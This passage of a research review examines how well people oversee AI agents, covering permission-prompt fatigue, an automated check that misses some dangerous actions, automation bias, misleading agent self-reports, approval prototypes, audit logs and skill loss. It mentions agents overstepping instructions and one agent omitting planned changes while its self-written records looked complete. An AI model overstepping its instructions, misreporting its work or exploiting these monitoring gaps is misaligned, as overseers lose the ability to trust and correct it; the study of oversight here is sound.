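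Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making the automated check the default. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which removes one opportunity for bias. But Anthropic had an interest in choosing commands that its check would recognise, which would inflate the 89 per cent. Obvious commands would have helped the testers too. The check missed 11 per cent of the planted commands, whereas an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The same article warns that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

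Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. That figure matters because a tester who refused 5 per cent of prompts at random would stop 5 per cent of dangerous commands without reading any of them. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the late-session result may be little better than chance.

Willison (2026), in a blog post on the study, accepts that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, though he notes that the check still lets through 11 per cent. That seems fair. The exact refusal rate may not apply to other workplaces, but the true rate would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

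### What these rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 actions, 5 of which are harmful, and has the same chance of catching each harmful one.

| Share of harmful actions caught | Average number caught | Average number let through | Chance of catching all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as late in a session | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 17%, as early in a session | 0.85 | 4.15 | 1 in 7,000 |
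| 89%, as with the automated check | 4.45 | 0.55 | 56% |

The tired reviewer catches nothing 77 per cent of the time, and the fresh one 39 per cent of the time. Preventing fatigue would catch, on average, 0.6 more harmful actions per 1,000 actions reviewed. If each review takes half a minute, reviewing all 1,000 takes more than eight hours. The fresh reviewer therefore spends about 10 hours for each harmful action caught, and the tired one about 33. Such reviewing might still be worthwhile if one harmful action could destroy a company's database, but there are probably better ways to spend the time.

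The problem would be hard to detect from approval rates. A perfect reviewer's rate would be 99.5 per cent, and the other two reviewers' rates would be above 99.9 per cent if they approved everything harmless.

The automated check does far better, but it has a 44 per cent chance of letting at least one harmful action through. A company that relied on it would still need backups and ways to undo damage.

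### Automation bias and complacency

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a test of this bias with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, and had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

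The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct directions about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Their general doubt about the aid evidently didn't lead them to check it at the right moments.

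Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at that total could overlook the new kind of error that came with the aid.

Complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people track a target and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse than the second at noticing malfunctions the routine missed.

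This difference disappeared when watching for malfunctions was the only task, and people detected them very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Busy people seem to shift their attention from whatever appears stable to work that demands an immediate response. An invoice clerk with a queue of 200 payments is in that position, as is a programmer whose agent interrupts with a prompt. Giving the checking to someone with no other duties might help, although Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display suggests the shifts would have to be short.

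### People who check and still miss the error

Some people inspect the work and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

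In 65 of the 71 cases, participants had done some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but it was often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund reveals the defect, because the total should be zero, while testing it with a cancelled charge seems sensible but doesn't reveal it. A person has to suspect the right kind of error before a check is useful. Even then, they may not recognise the error when it appears. Participants produced output that exposed a defect in 35 cases, but in five of them they failed to recognise what it meant.

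Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of these defects and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this pattern holds more widely, a company can't expect staff to become good checkers just by using the system a lot, and staff who lose skill in the underlying work would also get worse at checking it.

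### Explanations that reassure

An agent can also show people how it reached its answer, which should make errors easier to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The agent browsed the web, and its display listed its plan and actions beside screenshots of the pages it visited.

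One task in the opening study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The next study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can choose the right website and then copy the wrong number from it.

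The researchers then built a display that combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the supporting evidence. It helped people find errors faster, but overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with this display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. The ticks beside the requirements were based on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick that could mislead people who trusted it.

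These studies are small, and rating your confidence is different from deciding whether to pay an invoice. Still, they suggest a concrete way that inspection could make people more comfortable without giving them more control.

### When human approval makes decisions worse

People can also reject correct answers, so counting the errors they catch doesn't show whether involving them improves the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. It compared results using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g*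 = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
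| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell short of the better party by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, though that gain was uncertain because few experiments tested creative work. Approving or refusing an agent's action is a choice between fixed options, the type of task on which the combination did worse. One possible reason is that the person and the AI usually both made the whole decision, instead of each doing the part they were better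 at. Only three experiments divided the work in advance.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updates the earlier review to cover newer systems. The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in that review. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though the analysis can't show that the division caused this. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the results are similar to the earlier review's and come from an almost entirely different set of studies, which makes the main finding more credible.

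The earlier review found that explanations had no significant effect, while the update found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. That gain is compatible with the false confidence in the browsing studies. If an AI is usually right, explanations that lead people to accept more of its answers, right or wrong, will raise their average score but also let more errors through. Researchers can judge explanations as a safeguard only if they report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

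For staged automation, these results suggest that human approval may help at first but do harm as the system becomes better than the people who check it. Removing the approver may then improve average accuracy. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that a less accurate person could still be worth keeping to prevent rare and very serious errors. Anthropic's experiment tested that kind of error, and the testers rarely caught it. A company that wants people to prevent such errors will need something better than a long series of approval prompts.

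### From one session to years of work

Participants in the flight simulation became complacent within about 20 minutes, and most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session. So fully skilled staff can start approving things unread on the first day, and oversight can fail before they lose any skills.

It is harder to say whether this gets better or worse over the years. People might learn where a system tends to fail. Dissanayake's participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of their session and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. But few jobs provide such prompt feedback. A clerk who approves a fraudulent invoice may not hear about it for months. The effect of seeing a failure may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single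 correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this needs a larger test. If it holds up, seeing a system fail once a month would do little to keep people alert.

Participants also bring skills they learned elsewhere, often without AI. After years of automation, staff may have lost those skills or never acquired them. Most participants also couldn't change the rules behind the actions they judged. Anthropic's testers could refuse a dangerous command, but deciding which commands the agent may propose is a much greater power.

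## Trials of AI systems that show their plans, rules and progress

Some prototypes give people that greater power by displaying an agent's plan before it acts and letting people correct the plan or the rules behind it. Three research teams have tested such systems with users. Long and colleagues tested DoubleAgents, the agent that organises seminars by email. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested PISTA, which edits spreadsheets one step at a time. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, tested a tool for reviewing a programming agent's plan before it writes any code. In all three trials, people felt more comfortable relying on the agent. But none of the teams planted errors and counted how many of them people caught, so there is much less evidence about how well people could control the agents.

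| System | Participants | Compared with | Test of understanding | Test of catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleAgents | 10, over two days | Nothing | None | None |
| PISTA | 16, for an hour | The same agent without the step-by-step display | Number of points in a spoken explanation | Number of problems found, out of an unknown total |
| Waypoint | 16, for about 70 minutes | The usual plan mode of Claude Code or Codex | Three-question quiz | None |

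### How DoubleAgents works

An organiser starts by stating a goal, such as filling four dates with four speakers, and supplies the speakers' addresses and a few old emails as examples of style. The system comes with six general rules, one of which covers when to stop writing to someone who doesn't reply. It then goes through the same steps each day:

1. It summarises the state of the task: which dates are full, who has replied, and when it last wrote to each speaker.
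2. It picks the written rules that fit this state.
3. It proposes a plan for the day, with a reason of about 40 words. The organiser can approve the plan, edit it or ask for another.
4. It turns the approved plan into actions, such as drafting an email, sending it or waiting for a reply. The organiser can change these too.
5. It drafts the emails and learns from the organiser's edits. If the organiser corrects the date format in one email, later drafts use the new format.
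6. It compares each reply with the rules. If no rule covers the reply, as with the professor who asked to speak by video, the organiser's answer becomes a new rule.

Organisers can also run a rehearsal in which AI models play the speakers and a day passes in a minute or two. This tests a rule better than reading it does, because organisers can see the rule's effects before a real speaker receives an annoying email.

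The arrangement depends heavily on steps 2 and 6. Long and colleagues tested step 2 on 30 situations from their user study. The system scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both choosing wrong rules and missing right ones. They counted a rule as right if a user had approved it during the study, so a bad rule that someone approved unread would have counted too. In a test of step 6, the system correctly judged whether the rules covered a speaker's message in 93 of 100 cases. At that rate, it would misjudge about three replies in a seminar series with 40. A false alarm would take the organiser a minute to deal with, but a missed case could lead the agent to apply a rule that doesn't fit.

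### What rising comfort could mean

The ten participants came from the researchers' university and used generative AI daily. They spent 40 minutes on each of two consecutive days scheduling a seminar with simulated speakers. Their average rating of how much they relied on the system rose from 4.90 out of 7 after the first day to 5.75 after the second. Their comfort with letting it both draft and send emails rose from about 3 before the trial to 4.3 at the end.

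Participants may have been right to rely on the system more. It had learned their preferences, and one participant reported making fewer edits the second time. But the ratings would also have risen if people had stopped checking. One participant said that because the system flagged unusual cases, "I skim" the other features now. That works only if the flags are reliable, because someone who skims is unlikely to find a case that the detector misses. But another participant, who had skimmed a reply and thought everything was settled, learned from a flag that it wasn't.

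Although participants grew more comfortable with the agent, they remained reluctant to let it send clarification emails without their approval. One explained that these emails usually fall outside the plan and the rules. This is the study's best evidence that participants' growing comfort was not indiscriminate, because it suggests that they were most cautious about tasks where the agent had the least guidance.

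Long and colleagues could have tested how well participants were checking by planting errors, such as a plan that offered one date to two speakers. The study would also have needed a comparison group to show that the readable rules made a difference, since people may grow comfortable with any system that works well for two days.

Two PhD students then used DoubleAgents to organise three real events, over 7, 4 and 12 days, and invited 27 speakers in total. Both valued being able to edit the rules, and one went back to rehearsing because real speakers did things that the rehearsals hadn't covered. The students approved every action, so the deployments didn't test what happens when the agent sends emails without approval.

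### PISTA and the feeling of having taken part

Most spreadsheet agents make all their changes and then summarise them. PISTA, which works inside Microsoft Excel, pauses after each important change and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of 500 numbers. The user can also ask why the agent chose that formula, correct only that step, or create a second version of the later steps and compare the two.

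Sabouri and colleagues had 16 people, mostly graduate students, do one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating prices from a list on another sheet. People met about the same share of the requirements with PISTA (53 per cent) as without it (50 per cent). They found 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but the researchers don't report this difference as statistically significant, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. It is also unclear how many problems there were to find.

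There was a clearer difference when people were asked afterwards what the agent had done and why. They made an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it. This is the strongest result on understanding in the three trials. But PISTA had just shown its users an explanation of every step, so they may have been repeating what they had read. The number of points also doesn't measure whether people could predict what the agent would do next. People who had used the ordinary agent talked mainly about its errors, which are useful for a supervisor to know about.

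People also trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues attribute this to users having been present while the agent built the spreadsheet, not to greater accuracy. That is worrying, because nearly half of the requirements remained unmet in both conditions. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant not needing to check as thoroughly, and saw this as a benefit for a company introducing it widely. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result. This is valuable if it makes people take responsibility, but it may also make them defend a spreadsheet that is wrong.

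Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. Several participants reported spotting discrepancies they would otherwise have missed, so PISTA may help people catch errors, even if the trial was too small to detect this. However, only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displays the formula and its data, although it should make errors easiest to find.

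### Waypoint and the plan as a contract

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, reviewed them quickly or limited their reading time. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. High approval rates, such as the 82 per cent the researchers cite from an earlier deployment, are therefore hard to interpret.

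The researchers designed Waypoint for people who won't read everything. Its plans show the consequential decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected, and collapse the technical detail. For each assumption, the plan states whether the agent found support for it in the code, took it from an outside source, will test it later or is merely asserting it. The plan also lists what the agent could not inspect. One interviewee had received a plan that a network restriction, recorded only in another team's documents, made impossible to carry out. A list of unread sources could prompt a developer to ask about such a restriction.

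Each phase of the plan ends with criteria for success. Some specify a test and its expected result, while others require human judgement. The agent may not mark the latter as passed. The developer can reject an assumption, edit the text, comment on a sentence or add a criterion, and the agent then produces a new version. The agent starts writing code only after the developer accepts the plan.

In the trial, 16 developers planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. Each planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the usual plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. On a five-point scale, they felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 compared with 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.88 compared with 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a quiz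 about the code and the plan did not differ significantly between the two planning methods.

The quiz was a crude measure of understanding because it had only three questions, and two of them were about the existing code. A developer can judge a plan well without remembering much of that code. Still, people became more willing to hand over the work without any measurable gain in understanding, so a company should not treat their willingness as proof that they understand the plan.

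With Waypoint, developers made 41 requests about the software's behaviour, its testing or how to build it, compared with 20 in the usual plan mode. But reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, so developers made about one such request every seven minutes in both cases. Waypoint may have helped mainly by keeping people engaged for longer. That is still valuable, given how many of the interviewees skimmed, but the trial can't show whether it would last once the tool became familiar.

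Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. They fulfilled 31 of the 33 requests that developers had succeeded in adding to the plans with Waypoint, and 11 of 18 without it. This is the most encouraging result in the three trials, because it concerns whether people's decisions affected what the agents did. However, the two sets of requests differed, and six of the seven failures without Waypoint involved planned tests, final checks or working in small stages. Waypoint probably makes those steps harder to skip, because it instructs the agent to record evidence for each criterion.

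All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, even though one, made without Waypoint, lacked the web and mobile changes listed in its plan. Some developers treat an accepted plan as proof of what the agent did, and they would have missed this. Waypoint's records could help, but the agent writes them itself, and 49 of the 210 criteria in its plans still awaited human judgement. The participants never saw the finished programs, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have used the records to find what was missing.

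### A shared record of who approved what

Each of these prototypes keeps its own kind of record. In many companies, a person's correction to an AI system's draft survives only as the final text or as a remark in a chat. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format that different companies' software could use to record such decisions.

In one example, a customer wants a refund. An agent drafts a reply and proposes a credit, but the amount is above the agent's limit, so it asks for a review. The reviewer changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to approve it before a different agent pays. Under the proposal, each event becomes an entry in a log that software can add to but not rewrite. The entry for the reviewer's correction contains the exact change, the reason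 and a content hash, a short code calculated from the text. If somebody later altered the text, the code would no longer match. An optional signature links an approval to the person who gave it.

The format also records an agent's "I should not decide this" separately from a failure to answer, whereas many systems record both in the same way. It records whether an agent is working in shadow, trial or production mode, so a company can evaluate a new agent before its output has real effects. This could be very useful in staged automation, because an investigator could establish years later when a system gained the power to act and who agreed to it.

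The proposal is an early draft, version 0.2. Two working versions of the software pass the same tests, which check that they follow the format. The tests don't measure whether the people whose decisions are logged decide well. A clerk who approved 200 invoices a day without reading them would still leave a valid signature for each one, and the log would mainly make the clerk easier to blame.

The recorded reasons may be more useful than the signatures, because if reviewers keep changing credits for the same reason, a manager can see that the rule is wrong and fix it. Shahid and colleagues also want companies to use these corrections to evaluate and improve agents. Raisch and Krakowski's account of automation suggests that the same record could then help a company remove the reviewers.

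### Written goals that people read differently

A complete and accurate record can still mislead people about what their colleagues want. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* describes three teams that work with AI, including the Microsoft researchers who wrote the paper. In a scientific team, an agent asked structured questions before writing any analysis code, and three members each gave a different answer to one question. Members of a machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective but had different ideas of its priorities, and they often didn't notice until their next meeting.

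The researchers' own team stored its goals as files that agents consulted first. The team's thinking often changed in meetings while the written goals stayed the same, so an agent can follow a goal exactly and still do something that nobody wants any more. By the time of writing there were also 186 meeting transcripts, too many for anyone to tell easily what an agent was taking into account.

The invoice team could have the same problem with a rule such as "pay small suppliers early". One clerk might take "small" to mean suppliers with few employees, another might take it to mean those with small invoices, and the agent might take it to mean those the company spends little with. All of them can read the rule, so none has a reason to ask what it means.

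The paper suggests checking whether people still agree on a goal or plan at "consequential moments", when a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. This is more realistic than asking everyone to constantly review every rule. The teams were small, and nobody has yet tested whether such checks prevent mistakes, but a few clear cases are enough to show that people can interpret the same document differently.

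### Effects that arise between systems

In *Coordination transparency* (2026), Jeremiah Bohr objects more broadly that interfaces built for human oversight create "governance illusions" when important outcomes result from machines coordinating with one another. The interfaces make people appear to be in control while the coordination happens beyond their effective reach.

Suppose five departments of a university each use DoubleAgents to invite the same famous professor. Each agent follows a sensible rule of giving up after three unanswered emails, and each organiser approves three polite messages. The professor receives fifteen messages, and although every dashboard is accurate, none shows the total.

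Feedback between systems can do more damage. For example, the invoice company might add a purchasing agent that prefers suppliers whose invoices clear quickly. The payment agent holds any invoice more than 50 per cent above a supplier's usual amount. Two suppliers, A and B, each normally bill €10,000 a month for packaging. In March, A bills €16,000 because of a special order, and the payment agent holds the invoice, so the purchasing agent moves all of A's orders to B. In April, B bills €20,000, the payment agent holds that invoice too, and the purchasing agent moves everything to A. In May, A bills €20,000, and the same thing happens.

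A clerk who inspects the April invoice sees a reasonable rule applied correctly, and a buyer who inspects the purchasing agent sees a good reason for each switch. But the two rules together cause both suppliers to be paid late, and neither display shows this.

Bohr proposes four remedies that apply to the interaction itself, all of which would help here. Interaction logging would record the holds and the switches in one sequence. Live monitoring could raise an alarm when orders moved back and forth. An intervention hook would let someone pause both agents at once. A boundary condition could forbid the purchasing agent from moving more than a fifth of a supplier's orders in a month. With that limit, B would have billed €12,000 in April, and the payment agent would have let the invoice through.

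The objection is therefore right about displays that cover only one system, but weaker as an argument against inspection in general. The clerk and the buyer could find the loop by comparing their logs, and they would need readable rules to know what to change. A log like the one Shahid and colleagues propose could make the comparison easier if both agents used it, but it would help less if one agent belonged to a supplier that kept its own records. Logging and monitoring also need somebody to pay attention, and the experiments with permission prompts give little reason to expect that. A limit on how many orders can move in a month works even when nobody is watching, but someone has to realise in advance that it is needed.

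## Measurements of skill with and without AI

A readable plan or log protects people's control only if someone can still recognise what is wrong with it. Researchers can measure that ability by taking the AI away and testing people. Studies have examined whether experienced people get worse, whether newcomers fail to learn, and whether AI can teach people skills they retain. The results differ between occupations, and most tests took place within hours or months of people starting to use AI.

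### Experienced doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors' performance is usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4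 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI or to carry on without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Detection also fell most at the two centres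 that had started with the highest rates, which could happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations (186 of 734), a lower rate than without AI in the first period. A randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34 per cent. Perhaps the doctors searched less well even with the AI's help, but a change in patients or workload would explain the low rates both with and without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

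If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably got used to waiting for its marker and searched less actively when it was off, rather than lost their skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. Patients would be harmed either way, but doctors can recover from a bad habit faster than from a lost skill.

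In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign possibility, that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths put more effort into other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, three of the study's researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

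### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger.

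| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

This trial does not support the Polish finding. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times their odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, although the two studies' intervals overlap. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse at the end and three did better.

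But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If people search less carefully only while they are used to having AI, the Polish study could detect this and the Norwegian one could miss it. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In Poland, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the decline there may have been mainly in smaller growths.

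*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, is closer to the Polish situation. Doctors at one hospital worked for three years in some rooms with AI and others without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and it rose among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas when the study began. This is evidence against rapid deskilling, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden a small loss.

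*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The measurements don't yet justify confidence that this worry is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

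### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A copilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

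The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. When the pilots flew towards the airport with both off, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They strayed from the assigned altitude five times, compared with once on autopilot, but that difference could be due to chance.

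The 16 pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Fifteen correctly tuned the older radio equipment, so they remembered how to use it. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land has to break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended too low. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't deal with it well. When one altimeter failed, five pilots didn't compare it with the others that still worked, and 12 left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who notices a problem must also diagnose it and respond.

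Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots years earlier or compare them with pilots who fly without automation, so their study can't prove that these pilots had once done better. A 1971 experiment that they describe partly fills that gap. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Bainbridge feared that operators would lose their manual skills, but in these studies manual control held up better than judgement.

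Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots may keep these skills by following closely what the automation does. That is plausible, but more conscientious pilots may both concentrate and navigate better whatever the automation does. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

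### Engineers learning a new tool

A newcomer has no existing skill to lose, so the useful comparison is with someone who learns the same thing without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, made this comparison in a randomised trial for Anthropic. They recruited 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

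According to Anthropic, the engineers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people most need when they supervise a coding agent. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more by doing so.

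Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the AI.

| What engineers did | Number of engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
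| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 engineers who asked the AI for explanations or about concepts scored about 69 per cent on average, close to the score of those who had no AI. The other 12 who had AI scored about 33 per cent. This difference does not prove that asking good questions protects learning, because the engineers chose how to use the AI. Those who understood Trio quickly may have had less need to hand the work to the AI. The engineers who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, which suggests that some of them were already struggling.

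The trial measured what people remembered minutes after a single session, and the AI users might have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial tested experienced people learning a new tool more than beginners entering a profession. Still, random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial interest in finding this result. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than the chat assistant did, because people have fewer questions to think through, but they did not test this.

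In one of the early trial runs, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25 per cent. Companies that want to know what staff can do without AI may therefore have to supervise the test.

### School students with two kinds of chatbot

The way an AI system gives help can also affect learning. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised in the ordinary way, some with a chatbot that would give them answers, and some with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem. Compared with ordinary practice, practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutor.

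In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than the students who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. The guided tutor avoided the harm, but its large advantage in practice led to no detectable gain in what students could do alone. A school that looked only at practice scores would have badly misjudged both systems.

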